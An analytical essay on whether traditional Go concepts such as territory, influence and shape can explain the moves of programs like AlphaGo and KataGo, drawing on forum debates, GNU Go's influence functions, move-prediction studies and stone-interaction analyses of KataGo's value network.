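Strong Go programs don't always try to take as much territory as possible, so territory explains fewer of their moves than it otherwise would. AlphaGo, for example, became known for "slack" moves, which gave up points for no visible reason. According to *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020), people first took these moves for mistakes. AlphaGo's training rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by 50, so the program did not favor efficient moves once it had secured a win.

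Most programs play less sharply once their estimated chance of winning reaches about 98 percent. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen use this pattern to look for cheating in online games. In one game, White played almost perfectly until move 86, when White's estimated chance of winning reached 98 percent. After that, White's moves became less sharp, but the estimate stayed the same. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen thought White was probably copying a program, but they had no confession or other hard evidence.

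KataGo is a partial exception, because its search also values the margin. For a final margin of x points, Wu adds two terms:

win term + 0.4 × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The win term is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, x₀ is the margin the network predicts when the search starts, and b is the width of the board. The factor was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 afterwards. The second term grows quickly around the expected margin and then flattens out, so it rewards KataGo for picking up a few likely points but adds little reward for taking risks to win by a huge margin.

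In this example with invented numbers, the two programs can evaluate the same two moves differently. Black is ten points ahead on a full board and can play either a safe move that gives up four points or a greedy one that gives up none. For simplicity, the calculation treats each expected lead as exact.

| | Safe move | Greedy move |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead | 6 points | 10 points |
| Chance of winning | 99.5% | 98% |
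| Win term | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| Score term | −0.053 | 0 |
| Total for KataGo | 0.937 | 0.960 |

A program that scores moves only by the win term chooses the safe move, while KataGo chooses the greedy one. If the greedy move won only 96 percent of the time, its total would fall to 0.920 and KataGo would also choose the safe move.

A commentator could fairly explain KataGo's choice in the table by saying that it takes more territory, since the extra four points decide the choice. The same explanation would be false for the other program's move, which takes less territory. The commentator could instead say that this move removes a risk, but would then have to name the risk, such as a cut or an invasion that no longer works.

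Sometimes a program gives up points without avoiding any identifiable risk. When twenty different moves all win 99.9 percent of the time, a program that ignores the margin of victory may choose among them on differences too small to mean anything. If it gives up three points on the left side, the explanation is probably that it rated the moves nearly equally. A few of these moves only look wasteful, because a stone played inside one's own secure territory loses no points under KataGo's scoring rules, though it loses one under Japanese rules.

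### Win rate and score lead

The difference between score lead and win rate causes trouble for people who study with programs. A player can have a positive score lead and still be likely to lose. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen give the example of a player who will probably lose by a little but has a small chance of capturing a large group. Suppose Black loses by 2 points four times in five, and otherwise wins by 30. Black's score lead, which is the average margin, is then 4.4 points, but Black's win rate is 20 percent.

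The estimated score and the win rate usually show the same player ahead, but they differ in how serious they make a mistake look. According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, a move that loses one point might lower the win rate by 5 percentage points early in the game and by 50 near the end, because fewer moves remain in which the lead could change hands.

They also describe a game in which Black starts with a large handicap. Black's score lead shrinks steadily, but the win rate stays above 90 percent for most of the game, then collapses when the lead drops below zero. A student who looks only at the win rate would search for some special meaning in the last bad move, and might find a sensible explanation for it, even though it was only one of many small mistakes.

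For these reasons they recommend score lead for human study. Strong players already estimate the value of moves in points, and a loss of one point means the same thing throughout the game. To test whether the estimates were stable, they played several games by hand between copies of KataGo, choosing each move after long analysis and setting komi so that the predicted result was a draw. The games reliably ended in draws. This supports the estimates, but the same network made the predictions and suggested the moves, so a consistent error would not have shown up.

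The win rate also assumes that a program will play the rest of the game. Rendu (2023), in *Go players should not trust AI win rate*, analysed a large database of online and professional games to see how often people win from a given position. Human win rates were well below the program's, even for 9 dan professionals, the highest rank. Rendu gives a formula that estimates a person's chance of winning from the score, the move number and the player's strength. In *Hare matches tortoise*, a player named jeromie makes the similar but less formal point that a position the program puts at 60 percent is still very close by human standards.

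A program with a 99 percent chance of winning can safely give away four points because it will make few further mistakes, but a student with the same lead who copies its slack moves may need those points later.

### What the ownership map leaves out

An ownership map is more useful for explaining a move when it can be compared with a second map. In the corner problem from the previous section, Black had to choose between B1 and R17. After B1 and White's reply at R17, the map gives the corner to Black. After R17 and White's reply at B1, it gives the corner to White. Subtracting the second map from the first shows the 16 points that B1 gains in the corner and the 10 that it loses on the right. This is a decent contrastive explanation because it shows the student where the gain is and how large it is.

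A single map is much less informative, and it can invite a circular explanation. Before Black moves, a good network will probably colour the corner black because it predicts that Black will play B1. A commentator who then explains B1 by saying that the corner is Black's territory is treating a result of the expected move as the reason for it.

The change in score lead has a similar limitation. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen define the effect of a move as the estimated margin after it minus the estimated margin before it. If the estimates were perfect, the best move would always have an effect of zero, since the earlier estimate already included it. B1 would score 0 and R17 −6. The effect is good for finding mistakes, but it can't show what a correct move achieved.

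Maps also don't show how points depend on each other. In the example of ten points at 0.3, if Black is five points behind on the rest of the board after komi, the expected result is a loss by two points. The map and the expected result are the same whether the ten points all depend on one group or are each decided independently. If they depend on one group, Black has a 65 percent chance of getting all of them and winning by five. If they are independent, Black needs at least eight of the ten to win, and the chance of that is only about 26 percent. A move that turns ten small disputes into one large fight could therefore be excellent for Black without any change on the map that would explain it.

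Even comparing the two maps does not explain why B1 saves Black. The comparison would look the same if the saving move were at A1, or if Black lived by capturing a white stone outside. B1 works because it is the middle of three empty points, which neither map shows. A student who had only the maps would have to run the program again to find out what happens in a wider space.

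## Influence and thickness

By the end of a game, influence has either turned into points or produced none, so the final score can't show how much influence there was.

Influence is the effect of stones on the play around them, while thickness is the strength of the stones themselves. Robert Jasiek, who has written several books of Go theory, treats influence as a property of a point on the board and thickness as a property of a stone or group in *A vague treatise on influence*, a thread on a players' forum. The corner group with eyes at A1 and C1 is completely safe but has no influence, since White's stones surround it. A lone stone on a 4-4 point early in the game has plenty of influence but isn't thick, because the opponent can still take the corner.

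People often confuse influence with thickness. Spight points out in the same thread that players also use "influence" to translate Japanese words for power or outside strength, which is close to thickness. Someone who says a wall "has influence" may mean that it is strong or that it affects the points in front of it, and only the second depends on what else is nearby.

### Zobrist's numbers

Programmers needed a definition of influence that a computer could apply. In 1969 Albert Zobrist published a numerical function, which Bouzy's *Mathematical morphology applied to computer go* describes. The program gives every black stone a value of 64, every white stone −64 and every empty point 0. It then makes four passes over the board. In each pass, every point with a positive value adds 1 to each neighbour, and every point with a negative value subtracts 1 from each neighbour.

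On a board of 5 lines by 5, suppose that Black has a wall from C1 to C5, White has a single stone on E3, and it is Black's turn. In the first pass D3 gains 1 from the wall and loses 1 to the white stone, so it stays at 0, while E2 and E4 drop to −1. After four passes the two columns to the right of the wall have these values:

| Row | Column D | Column E |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | −1 |
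| 3 | 6 | −68 (white stone) |
| 2 | 6 | −1 |
| 1 | 7 | 0 |

Column D leans towards Black, the two corners are neutral, and White seems to control the middle of column E. But Black can play D3, and then White has no room for two eyes. The stone is dead and all ten points will be Black's.

If the program removes the white stone before it starts, every value comes out positive, which is correct. In *Another approach to Moyos*, the GNU Go manual prescribes this repair for a related method. But the program must then determine which stones are alive before it can calculate influence. The wall's influence also depends on life and death. In the forum thread *influence concensus map*, a player named Vio objects that a wall with eyes has much more influence than a bare line of stones, and doubts that anyone could assign a value to a point without considering life and death.

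Zobrist may not have been trying to measure influence. In *Complex Preprocessing for Pattern Recognition*, he explains that his program "smeared" numbers over the board to find out which stones belonged together, and he compares the method to the flow of heat. Bouzy suspects that Zobrist wanted to find territory, but thinks he measured influence instead.

### From influence to territory

Bouzy's own method starts in much the same way and then takes most of the result back. It uses two operations from image processing:

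- Dilation spreads a colour outwards. If a point is empty or black and has no white-valued neighbour, the program adds the number of its black-valued neighbours to its value.
- Erosion wears the edges away. The program subtracts 1 from a black-valued point for each neighbour that is neutral or white, and stops at zero.

White's points follow the same rules with the signs reversed. After n dilations the program makes 1 + n(n − 1) erosions, just enough to leave a lone stone in the open with no territory.

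The GNU Go manual gives the example of two black stones with one empty point between them. The value of that point rises to 2, 4 and 8 over three dilations, while smaller values spread around the stones. Seven erosions then leave only the stones and the 8 between them, and the program counts one point of territory. This slightly overstates Black's territory, since White could threaten to cut there and make Black fill the point.

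GNU Go used dilation and erosion to distinguish three concepts. Five dilations and 21 erosions gave territory, five dilations and ten erosions gave frameworks, and four dilations with no erosions gave a still looser "area". In this scheme, influence and territory differ only in how much of the spread remains after erosion.

Bouzy writes that his algorithm "is very robust and never yields bad results". He recommends four or five dilations, but according to the GNU Go manual, the version with four often does badly, for instance with territory on the sixth line. GNU Go's developers found that the version with five agreed fairly well with strong players, but they had no way to tune it and replaced it for most purposes.

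The replacement, which the manual sets out in GNU Go's *Influence Function*, lets influence radiate from every living stone and fall off exponentially with distance. Stones and tight connections block it. If w and b are the white and black influence at a point, the program's first estimate of White's hold on it is

((w − b) / (w + b))³

With w = 30 and b = 10, this gives White an eighth of a point. The manual calls this guess "still far off", and the program corrects it in several ways. It lowers the values in the centre, where territory is hard to make. It also places imaginary enemy stones wherever an invasion looks possible, including the 3-3 point under a handicap stone.

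Spight (2012) remarked in *Influence in go* that Go programmers still disagreed about how to estimate influence many years after Zobrist. He proposed a function in which a stone has an influence of 1 on each adjacent point, halving with each further step. On a large empty board, the stone's total influence is almost 16 points, which Spight considered too much for a stone in the centre but about right for one on a 4-4 point.

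He tried the function on old Japanese games. After 102 moves of one game it put Black ahead by 5.4 points, and Black went on to win by 9. In another it put White ahead by 9.3 points after 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. Spight thought the second estimate too high. Another member, topazg, objected that White might have been ahead and then played badly. Neither could settle this in 2012, but a modern program could evaluate the position after move 100.

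In all these functions, influence depends mainly on distance. Uberdude, another forum member, doubted that any smooth decay of influence with distance could work in a game where moving a stone by one line can change who controls an area.

### Counting stones that face outwards

Jasiek rejects distance altogether. One of his readers, daal, paraphrases his definition of influence. Living stones outside an area have influence there to the extent that they make it easier for their own side to link up, survive and surround points, and harder for the other side. In the exact version, connection, life and territory each have numbered degrees, which a player finds by imagining sequences of moves at the point in question for both colours. The player ought to repeat this after every move. Jasiek admits that this takes effort, and daal could not imagine trying to apply it.

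Jasiek has a much quicker method for judging joseki, which is to count Black's stones with significant outside influence and subtract White's. In *Counting Discussion Continued from "Game 4"* (2014), he gives a two-stone black corner enclosure the values 2, 11 and 2, meaning that Black has two more stones than White, 11 points of territory, and two more influence stones than White.

This is easy to use until people disagree about which stones count. In the same thread, Uberdude asked why a wall of six stones in one of Lee Sedol's games counted as only four influence stones. Jasiek answered that the others were hidden behind a black group at the bottom. This is reasonable, but a player has to judge by eye which stones are hidden. A year later, in *On "How do you think about this joseki?"* (2015), he conceded that he could not define the distinction exactly and had only about a dozen principles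 that work in most practical cases.

The definitions of influence that are easy to compute leave out what makes stones strong, and the one that includes it takes too much work to use during a game. This is consistent with DeepMind's statement that influence "cannot be measured exactly". Baker and Fan add, however, that AlphaGo's value network gave its judgement of influence "subtlety and precision". Nobody can check that precision without a way to measure influence, and AlphaGo's wins don't establish it, because winning depends on many other things.

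### Is influence only unsettled territory?

There is a simple argument that influence needs no measure of its own:

1. Only points decide the game.
2. Influence that never gains or protects a point makes no difference to the result.
3. The worth of influence is therefore the number of points it will bring, with each point weighted by its probability.

GNU Go counts a point with a 40 percent chance of becoming White's territory as 0.4 points for White. Jasiek similarly values the first stone on a 4-4 point at 14 points, seven for current territory and seven for territory that its influence will make later. KataGo's ownership map likewise counts points that depend on future fights.

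Programs that counted only territory played badly. Müller reports in *Counting the Score* that, in his experience, such an evaluation leads to greedy play and overextended positions. Many good moves, such as those that make good shape or defend against a hidden threat, hardly change the territorial count and may even seem to lower it. GNU Go added a separate bonus for moves that strengthen or weaken stones. But these programs forecast territory crudely. A perfect forecast would already include the points that a strong group gains in later fights, so their poor play shows only that expected territory is hard to calculate.

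A better objection is that a map of expected points doesn't show where the points come from. Black may use a wall on the left to chase a white group across the board, and surround territory on the right as White runs. A good map would show those points on the right and give the correct total, but a student looking at it would see no connection between the points and the wall. Influence can therefore explain why Black expects the points, even if it is worth exactly that many.

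### Twelve points, three ways

Even as a measure of worth, expected points leave something out. Suppose that Black can choose between three positions, each of which promises 12 points on average:

- Black has 12 secure points.
- Black has a wall and must attack with it. The attack gains 30 points with a probability of 40 percent and otherwise nothing.
- Black has a stronger wall. Black can attack with the same chances, or use the threat of an attack to take 12 points safely.

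Black is behind by either 9.5 or 14.5 points on the rest of the board, and will find out which before having to decide how to use the wall. The table shows Black's chance of winning (the numbers are invented).

| Black is behind elsewhere by | Secure points | Wall that must attack | Wall with a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 points | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| 14.5 points | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Either, equally likely | 50% | 40% | 70% |

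The expected points add up to 12 in every case, so they can't explain why Black should prefer the third position. The strong wall is better because Black can wait and then choose the kind of result the game requires. A value network trained on wins and losses can reflect this advantage, since Black would win more often from positions like the third in training.

Müller describes a similar pair of positions in which Black can either try to kill a white group or defend and let it live. Defending wins safely when Black is ahead, but when Black is behind, only the attack offers a chance. The local fight is the same in both positions, so a program that always maximises the expected score must choose wrongly in one of them.

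Someone who thinks that influence is only unsettled territory could reply that the mistake was to use an average. A forecast that kept the probability of every possible final margin, as KataGo's network does, would distinguish the first two positions. It would also distinguish the third if it accounted for Black's later choice. I think this reply is right only if the forecast covers the whole board at once.

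Müller shows two white corners that are each secure on their own, but Black has a move that threatens both, and White can save only one. Adding separate forecasts for the two corners would miss this. Walls often gain points this way, by making two distant threats work together.

### Move 37

In the second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move was a shoulder hit on the fifth line. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally from an enemy stone, on the side facing the centre, to press it towards the edge. Players commonly use it against a stone on the third line. White then crawls along that line and gains two empty points under each stone, while Black builds a wall on the fourth. If Black plays it against a stone on the fourth line, as AlphaGo did, White gains three points under each stone. Players had long considered this too much territory to give up for influence.

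DeepMind put the chance that a human would play the move at about one in 10,000. The figure came from a network trained to predict the moves of human experts, so it measures how unusual the move was, not how good it was or how confident AlphaGo was in it. The figure is also hard to verify, because a full-board position like this one hardly ever occurs twice.

The move's low probability makes its selection more informative about the search. In the formula that KataGo uses to steer its playouts, an untried move with a probability of one in 10,000 would have a bonus of only 0.011 after 10,000 playouts. If AlphaGo's search started from a similar figure, the move needed a distinctly better value than its rivals for the search to explore it. The evaluation of the resulting positions must explain the choice, since the network's prediction of what people play cannot.

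Commentators have since explained the move by influence, saying that Black gave White territory on the side and gained strength towards the centre, where the new stone worked together with Black's other stones. This account is probably true of the position, and it identifies the part of the old principle that failed, which is the assumption that a wall on the fifth line could never be worth giving up three points per stone. AlphaGo judged that it was worth it in this position.

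The appeal to influence is much weaker as an explanation of why AlphaGo chose this move. Many other moves would also have strengthened Black in the centre, so the explanation must also cover why AlphaGo preferred this one. A player could improve it by naming the stones that the move is supposed to work with, removing them, and checking whether a program still chooses the shoulder hit. If it does, those stones were not the reason.

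### The early 3-3 invasion

In the second case, the programs gave influence to the opponent instead. A player can invade the corner under an opponent's 4-4 stone by playing at the 3-3 point. Players who followed older theory accepted this late in the game but disapproved of it in the opening. The strategy blog Resigning in Sente (2021) describes the old view that the invader takes the corner and keeps sente but is completely sealed in, while the defender becomes thick.

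The details matter, because AlphaGo did not simply play the old sequence earlier. Suppose that White has a stone on D4.

1. Black invades at C3. White blocks at D3, and Black extends to C4 to make room along the left side.
2. In the textbook sequence, Black then plays D2, bending around the end of White's wall. White stops this at E2.
3. Black connects at C2. White protects the weak point at E3 by playing F3. If Black cuts at E3 now, White can capture the stone at E4.
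4. Black's corner is secure, but White has gained E2 and F3, which close the wall and remove its main weakness.

AlphaGo innovated by leaving out the four moves at D2, E2, C2 and F3. Baker and Fan explain that this leaves the corner slightly less secure, but Black can either escape along the left side or finish the sequence later, and if White prevents one, Black does the other. Black has taken territory and given White only moderate influence.

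The old concepts explain this change well. The textbook moves help Black live, but they also make White's wall thick, and Black doesn't need that help yet. A player can check on the board that without F3 the wall has a gap. This explanation is consistent with the old judgement that the full sequence gives away too much influence, but it shows that Black can invade without giving White a thick wall.

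But some of the change came from valuing walls less in general. Baker and Fan also describe AlphaGo's variation of the Magic Sword, a famously complicated joseki. White gives Black a powerful wall in exchange for territory and then plays close to it, judging that the wall is worth less than it looks. If Black doesn't reinforce the wall, White may even be able to attack it. Most players would not have considered this variation.

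The lower value placed on walls also affected the stone on the 4-4 point, which players had valued partly because an invasion would give it outside influence. Jasiek's *The AI revolution and the 3-3 opening point* describes the invasion as an attempt to get an equal result or make the 4-4 stone inefficient. The European Go Federation's *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof* said it was too early to call the 4-4 stone bad. It reported that some players thought the usual approach from outside was the problem and wanted to invade at once, while others were trying to ignore the invasion and play elsewhere.

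Players still reason about influence. In European Go Journal's *Let's Study with AI* (2024), a player using KataGo to review a team match explains that he decided against the 3-3 invasion because his opponent already had walls in the upper part of the board and he didn't want to give him more influence. This is the traditional objection to the invasion, but he applies it to a particular position rather than to the opening as a whole.

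### A new price or an empty word

One reading of these cases is that the concept of influence still holds, but players overvalued outside walls until the programs corrected them. The other is that influence no longer explains anything if people have to get its value from a program. If a commentator learns from KataGo that a wall is worth eight points and then says that White is ahead because the wall is worth eight points, the commentator is only repeating KataGo's evaluation.

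Players disagree about how much AI has changed Go theory. In *Narratives/concepts of go?*, dhu163 writes that AI has very much changed it, and that people are now sure of things that used to be vague. Jasiek answers that AI has changed no theory and has only led people to revise some of their informal ideas. In *On AI vs human thinking*, jlt maintains that programs can teach good shapes and new joseki but can't explain their moves by concepts such as influence. Gomoto replies that he learned a lot about influence by reviewing games with a program. Jlt and Gomoto could both be right, since a player can learn how much walls are worth from a program's moves even if the program can't explain them in those terms.

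The second reading is less damaging than it sounds, because players never had an independent way to value influence. In *Counting Influence*, a thread from before the programs, one member tries to value a wall by assuming that a joseki is even. Black has gained about 20 points in the corner, while White has a wall and the next move elsewhere, so the wall should be worth roughly ten points. That value depends on the joseki being even, which players accepted because generations of professionals had played it. Using the ten points to show that the joseki is even would therefore be circular. Programs at least estimate the score without assuming that the joseki is even.

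A player can still use the concept of influence to predict how the value of a wall will vary. Before consulting a program, the player can say that a wall should be worth more if it has eyes, if the area in front of it is open, or if there is a weak enemy group nearby, and less if the opponent already has a safe group there. The player can test each claim, for example by adding the safe group, running the program again, and checking whether the score lead moves in the expected direction. If such predictions usually succeed, influence explains why the program prefers one wall to another, even if the player had to learn from the program how much walls are generally worth.

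Choosing between a wall and a corner is harder, because the player needs to know whether this wall is worth more than these ten points, not just the direction of each effect. In AlphaGo's short version of the 3-3 invasion, the missing stones at E2 and F3 explain why White's wall is worth less than in the textbook, but they don't show that it is worth less than Black's corner. On that question the first reading offers little beyond the program's own estimate, and "White doesn't get enough influence" mostly restates that estimate.

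## Shape

Shape is easier to define than influence because a player can often recognise a shape by looking at a dozen points, whereas influence depends on stones far across the board. But a name such as "knight's move" only describes where a stone is relative to another, and calling a move "good shape" still requires a reason.

### One shape, two verdicts

Two stones on the same line with one empty point between them form a one-space jump. If the second stone is also one line to the side, the shape is a knight's move. In an empty triangle, three stones of one colour occupy three corners of the smallest square on the grid, and the fourth is empty. Tami and Fairbairn (2018) report in *Japanese names for different types of moves* that the Go writer Mihori Sho observed that professionals can relay a game to each other by phone using such terms. The listener could place every stone from these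 terms but would not learn from them which moves were mistakes.

The empty triangle is the classic example of bad shape by the usual standards of liberties, eye space, connection and efficiency. Suppose Black has stones on K10 and L11 in the middle of an empty board. They touch only diagonally, but White can't easily separate them, because if White plays K11 or L10, Black can connect at the other point. If Black plays K11 before White plays at either point, the three stones form an empty triangle around L10, and Black has used a move to make a connection that was already safe. The chain also has only seven liberties, while three stones in a straight line would have eight.

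The black corner group from earlier sections, with stones on A2, B2, C2, D2 and D1, needs the same shape to survive. When Black plays B1, the new stone forms an empty triangle with A2 and B2 around A1, and another with B2 and C2 around C1. These two empty points are the group's eyes. The triangles are identical to the one in the centre, but White surrounds the corner group, so an enclosed point is worth far more to Black than an extra liberty.

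A single stone can also change how players judge a shape in the centre. If White already has a stone on L10, Black needs K11 to keep the two stones connected. Black's three stones are on the same points as before, but players would no longer call the triangle empty or the move wasteful.

The standards can also conflict. A one-space jump gets further than a stone placed next to its neighbour, but it leaves a gap where the opponent may be able to cut. Which is better shape depends on how strong the opponent is nearby. Anyone who explains a move by its shape therefore has to name the standard they are using. Calling K11 an empty triangle doesn't show that it is a bad move, but pointing out that it connects two stones that were already connected does, and a player can check this.

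### Teaching a program the names

Even strong players do not always agree on what to call a shape. Ikeda, Shishido and Viennot (2015), in *Machine-Learning of Shape Names for the Game of Go*, wanted a program that could refer to moves by the names people use. Six strong amateurs labelled 11,526 moves from 60 games, using a list of 71 names. All six labelled one of these games, and their first choices agreed for 82.2 percent of its moves. One move received five names: a block, a push-through, a cut, a turn and a *guzumi* (a cramped bend).

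The researchers then trained a decision tree, which chooses a name through a series of simple questions about the position. Its answers matched the players' first choices 82.0 percent of the time, about as often as the players matched each other. An older program from the same laboratory, with 554 handwritten rules, matched them 73.7 percent of the time. A professional who didn't know which names came from people gave the amateurs' names a score of 84.6 and the decision tree's 83.8.

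The tree's accuracy fell to 75.3 percent when it used only the pattern of nearby stones, and to 61.6 percent with the smallest pattern tested. Some names depend on facts that a small window can't show. To recognise an atari, for instance, the program has to count the liberties of a chain that may extend well beyond the window.

Ikeda and colleagues left out terms that refer to a move's purpose, such as attack, defence and ko threat. Their program can therefore identify a cut but can't judge whether the cut is good. They mention a commercial program that produces sentences like "The cut is a good move", which name and praise a move without explaining why it is good. In a later paper, Ikeda's group treated naming moves as one part of a future coaching program that would also have to give reasons.

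### How far patterns predict moves

If good local shape accounts for much of expert play, a program that uses little else should predict many expert moves. Stern, Herbrich and Graepel (2006) tested this in *Bayesian Pattern Ranking for Move Prediction in the Game of Go*. Their program recorded the stones around each move in 181,000 professional games, using windows of 14 sizes, from the immediate neighbours to the whole board. It kept the 12 million patterns that recurred and learned a value for each from the moves professionals chose over the alternatives. It also used a few simple features, such as liberties and distance to the edge.

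In 4,400 new games, the program ranked the professional's move first 34 percent of the time and among its top five 66 percent of the time. It did best in the first 30 moves, where it often matched the entire board to an earlier game, which is closer to remembering openings than to judging shape. It did worst where the players had to read out a local fight. Players who tried the program estimated its strength at 10 to 15 kyu, well below an average club player.

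*Computing Elo Ratings of Move Patterns in the Game of Go* (Coulom, 2007) did about as well with only 652 games and 16,780 shapes. Coulom treated each legal move as a team of features and multiplied their strengths. In one example, a move rescues a chain from atari (11.37), is near the edge (1.49), is close to each of the last two moves (2.84 and 3.08) and lies in an area that either side could still win (1.41). The product is about 209. The program divides this by the sum of the products for all legal moves to get the probability that an expert plays the move.

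The program predicted 34.9 percent of the expert moves in its test games. But Coulom wrote that always playing its first choice produces "a terribly weak Go player", which makes some good-looking moves and huge blunders. Such a player can lose badly despite its good shapes, because one blunder may give up more than dozens of them gain.

Part of this success also had little to do with shape. In Coulom's model, a move directly next to the opponent's last stone gets about 20 times as much weight as one on the far side of the board, other things being equal. Players usually answer nearby, so the location of the last stone helps a lot in predicting the next move. *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014) cites an earlier network whose accuracy fell by more than a third, from 34.6 to 21.8 percent, when it no longer received the previous moves.

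Deep networks did much better. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), Maddison, Huang and colleagues trained networks of different depths on games from an online server. Each added layer lets the network combine information from a wider area. The inputs also included liberties, recent moves and whether a ladder works, so the networks weren't limited to the stones within that area. For comparison, one of the researchers, a 6 dan amateur, tried to predict a sample of the same moves.

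| Predictor | Main information | Expert moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues | Patterns of up to the whole board | 34% |
| Coulom | Patterns, tactics and recent moves | 34.9% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 3 layers | About five points in each direction | 48.0% |
| Maddison and colleagues, 12 layers | Most or all of the board | 55.2% |
| 6 dan amateur | The whole board | 52%, give or take 5.8 |

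The test games differed between studies, so small gaps between their results mean little. The two networks in the table are easier to compare. The shallow one, which had a fairly local view, predicted 48 percent of the moves, and the deeper one predicted only seven percentage points more. But the deeper network was a much stronger player. Without any search, it beat the program GNU Go in 97 percent of games, compared with 62 percent for the shallow one. Its wider view may not account for all of this difference, since extra layers also let a network do more computation.

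Maddison and colleagues define good shape as patterns that "maximise long term effectiveness of stones". They print a game that their network won against a searching program and write that the network has clearly understood good shape, among other things. DeepMind makes a similar claim about AlphaGo Zero. In both cases, an example game can show that the program plays good shapes but not that it represents them. Linear probes test for representation more directly.

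The shapes in expert games might only reflect fashion. In *Reinforcement Learning of Local Shape in the Game of Go*, Silver, Sutton and Müller (2007) avoided this problem by training their program on games against itself. It started with over a million features, based on small fragments of the board, and learned how much each was worth. It picked out hundreds of shapes that, they write, expert players would recognise as significant. This is decent evidence that some traditional shapes matter in the game itself and are more than custom.

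### From human moves to KataGo's

All these programs predicted human moves. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) instead tested against the moves of a strong program, KataGo, in 2,000 undecided positions from the middle of games between strong amateurs. KataGo searched each position with 400 visits, and the first choice of its policy network without search matched the move it chose after searching 74.0 percent of the time. The amateurs had played the move chosen by the search 39.5 percent of the time. A network trained separately for *Monte Carlo Search Algorithms Discovering Monte Carlo Tree Search Exploration Terms* (2024) predicted KataGo's moves 57.75 percent of the time, though in different positions.

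The policy network takes the whole board as input, so 74 percent is not a measure of shape. It does limit how much shape at first sight can explain. In about a quarter of these positions, the search chose a move other than the policy network's top move, so a commentator who described only why that top move looked natural would have explained a move that KataGo didn't choose.

The amateurs' 39.5 percent counts only matching moves, so it may understate how often their sense of shape was right. In the other 60.5 percent of positions, they may have chosen equally good shape in a less valuable part of the board, or a move that KataGo rated a fraction of a point lower.

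Calculation also helps predict the moves of the best human players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) added the results of a chess program's search to a network that imitates human chess players. This raised the share of correct predictions from 60.1 to 66.1 percent for fast games by players rated above 3,000, but hardly helped for those rated between 2,500 and 2,800. Carlson reports the same pattern in Go. Very strong players apparently recognise plausible moves, then check them and reject some that look right.

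### Taking stones off the board

To test whether stones work together in a program's evaluation, Zhou and colleagues removed some and observed how the evaluation by KataGo's value network changed. They measured White's advantage by the log-odds of winning, v = log(p / (1 − p)), where p is White's chance of winning according to the network. A value of 0 means an even game, and positive values favour White.

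For a set S of stones, they define the interaction as

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T), summed over every subset T of S

Here v(T) is White's advantage when the stones in T are on the board and the other stones under study are not, and |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones in the two sets. For two stones this gives four boards. Suppose that White's advantage is 0 with neither stone, 0.4 with only the first, 0.3 with only the second, and 1.2 with both. Then

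I = 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.3 + 0 = 0.5

White's chance of winning is 50 percent with neither stone, about 60 percent with only the first, 57 percent with only the second and 77 percent with both. If the stones' separate effects simply added together, White's chance with both would be 67 percent. The interaction of 0.5 measures the extra effect of having both stones.

This is a good mathematical version of what players mean when they say that stones work together. It also covers wasted moves. If the two stones together had given only 0.5, the interaction would have been −0.2, because the second stone would have partly repeated the work of the first. The extra stone in an empty triangle should often give a negative interaction.

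The number of boards doubles with every stone. Three stones require eight boards, ten require 1,024, and thirty would require more than a billion. Zhou and colleagues therefore studied ten stones at a time, five of each colour, in positions from games that KataGo played against itself. All other stones stayed in place.

The researchers distinguished two kinds of interaction. An AND interaction has an effect only when all its stones are present, as when three stones together surround an enemy group. An OR interaction has an effect when at least one of its stones is present, as when either of two stones would save a group. Since the network's output can be divided between the two kinds in many ways, the researchers chose the division that minimized the total size of the effects.

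In the first experiments, between 80 and 85 percent of the resulting interactions had a negligible effect. Many of the others involved many stones, which the researchers traced to lopsided boards. KataGo's network learned from games in which Black and White have similar numbers of stones. If five white stones are removed, White is as badly off as if Black had made five free moves, and removing one more can barely lower White's chances. After the researchers corrected for this by subtracting an average value for each degree of imbalance, more than 90 percent of the interactions in 50 positions were small.

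Interactions among fewer stones are also more useful for teaching. In one illustration, three interactions, each among three stones, carried over from one position to another, but an interaction among eight stones did not. A pattern that requires eight particular stones is unlikely to recur in other games, so a student could rarely use it as a shape.

### What the professionals recognised

A single position still had about 100 to 250 interactions that mattered, too many for anyone to learn from. The researchers therefore looked for combinations of stones that appeared in many of them and, guided by professional players, picked out 50 by hand. They calculated the value of a combination T as

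φ(T) = Σ (|T| / |S|) × I(S), summed over every S that contains all of T

where I(S) includes both kinds of interaction. A pair of stones thus gets the whole of its own interaction and two thirds of any three-stone interaction that includes it. If the pair's own interaction is 0.5 and the only other one is −0.3, the pair is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Positive values favour White.

Several results fitted the professionals' judgement. In one game, adding a particular white stone to a combination lowered its value, and the professionals also considered that stone a low-value move. In a second game, a combination was worth more with a white stone that protected four others than with a stone they thought did little. In a third, two combinations of three stones were each worth more than the four stones together. The professionals explained that once either shape was in place, the fourth stone wasted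 a move, which is the standard criticism of inefficient shape.

Other results puzzled the professionals. In the third game, stones 6 and 7 had a value of 1.00 in combination with stone 8 but −1.15 in combination with stone 3, and the professionals couldn't see why the first combination should favour White and the second Black. In a fourth game, stones 1, 2 and 3 were worth 1.34 with stone 4 and −1.71 with stone 9, which also conflicted with ordinary ideas about shape. A value of 1.34 by itself would multiply White's odds by almost four. In a further example, the professionals thought that White was ahead because it had caught two black stones, but the values of two combinations that included one or other of those stones didn't fit this reading.

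Such cases may be new knowledge for people, as Zhou and colleagues suggest, but a surprising value could also come from the method.

### Problems with the method

The formula makes the agreement weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose that White's stone A adds 2.0 by itself, stones B, C and D have an interaction of 1.0, all four together have an interaction of 0.2, and there are no other interactions. The value of B, C and D is 1.0 + ¾ × 0.2 = 1.15, while the value of all four is 0.2. By the reasoning in the first game, A would be a poor move, yet playing A raises White's advantage by 2.2.

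This happens because the formula counts only interactions that contain the whole combination. When a stone is added, the formula leaves out everything that stone does alone or with only some of the others, so a fall in value doesn't show that the stone was wasted. The professionals may have judged those stones correctly, but the comparison doesn't confirm it.

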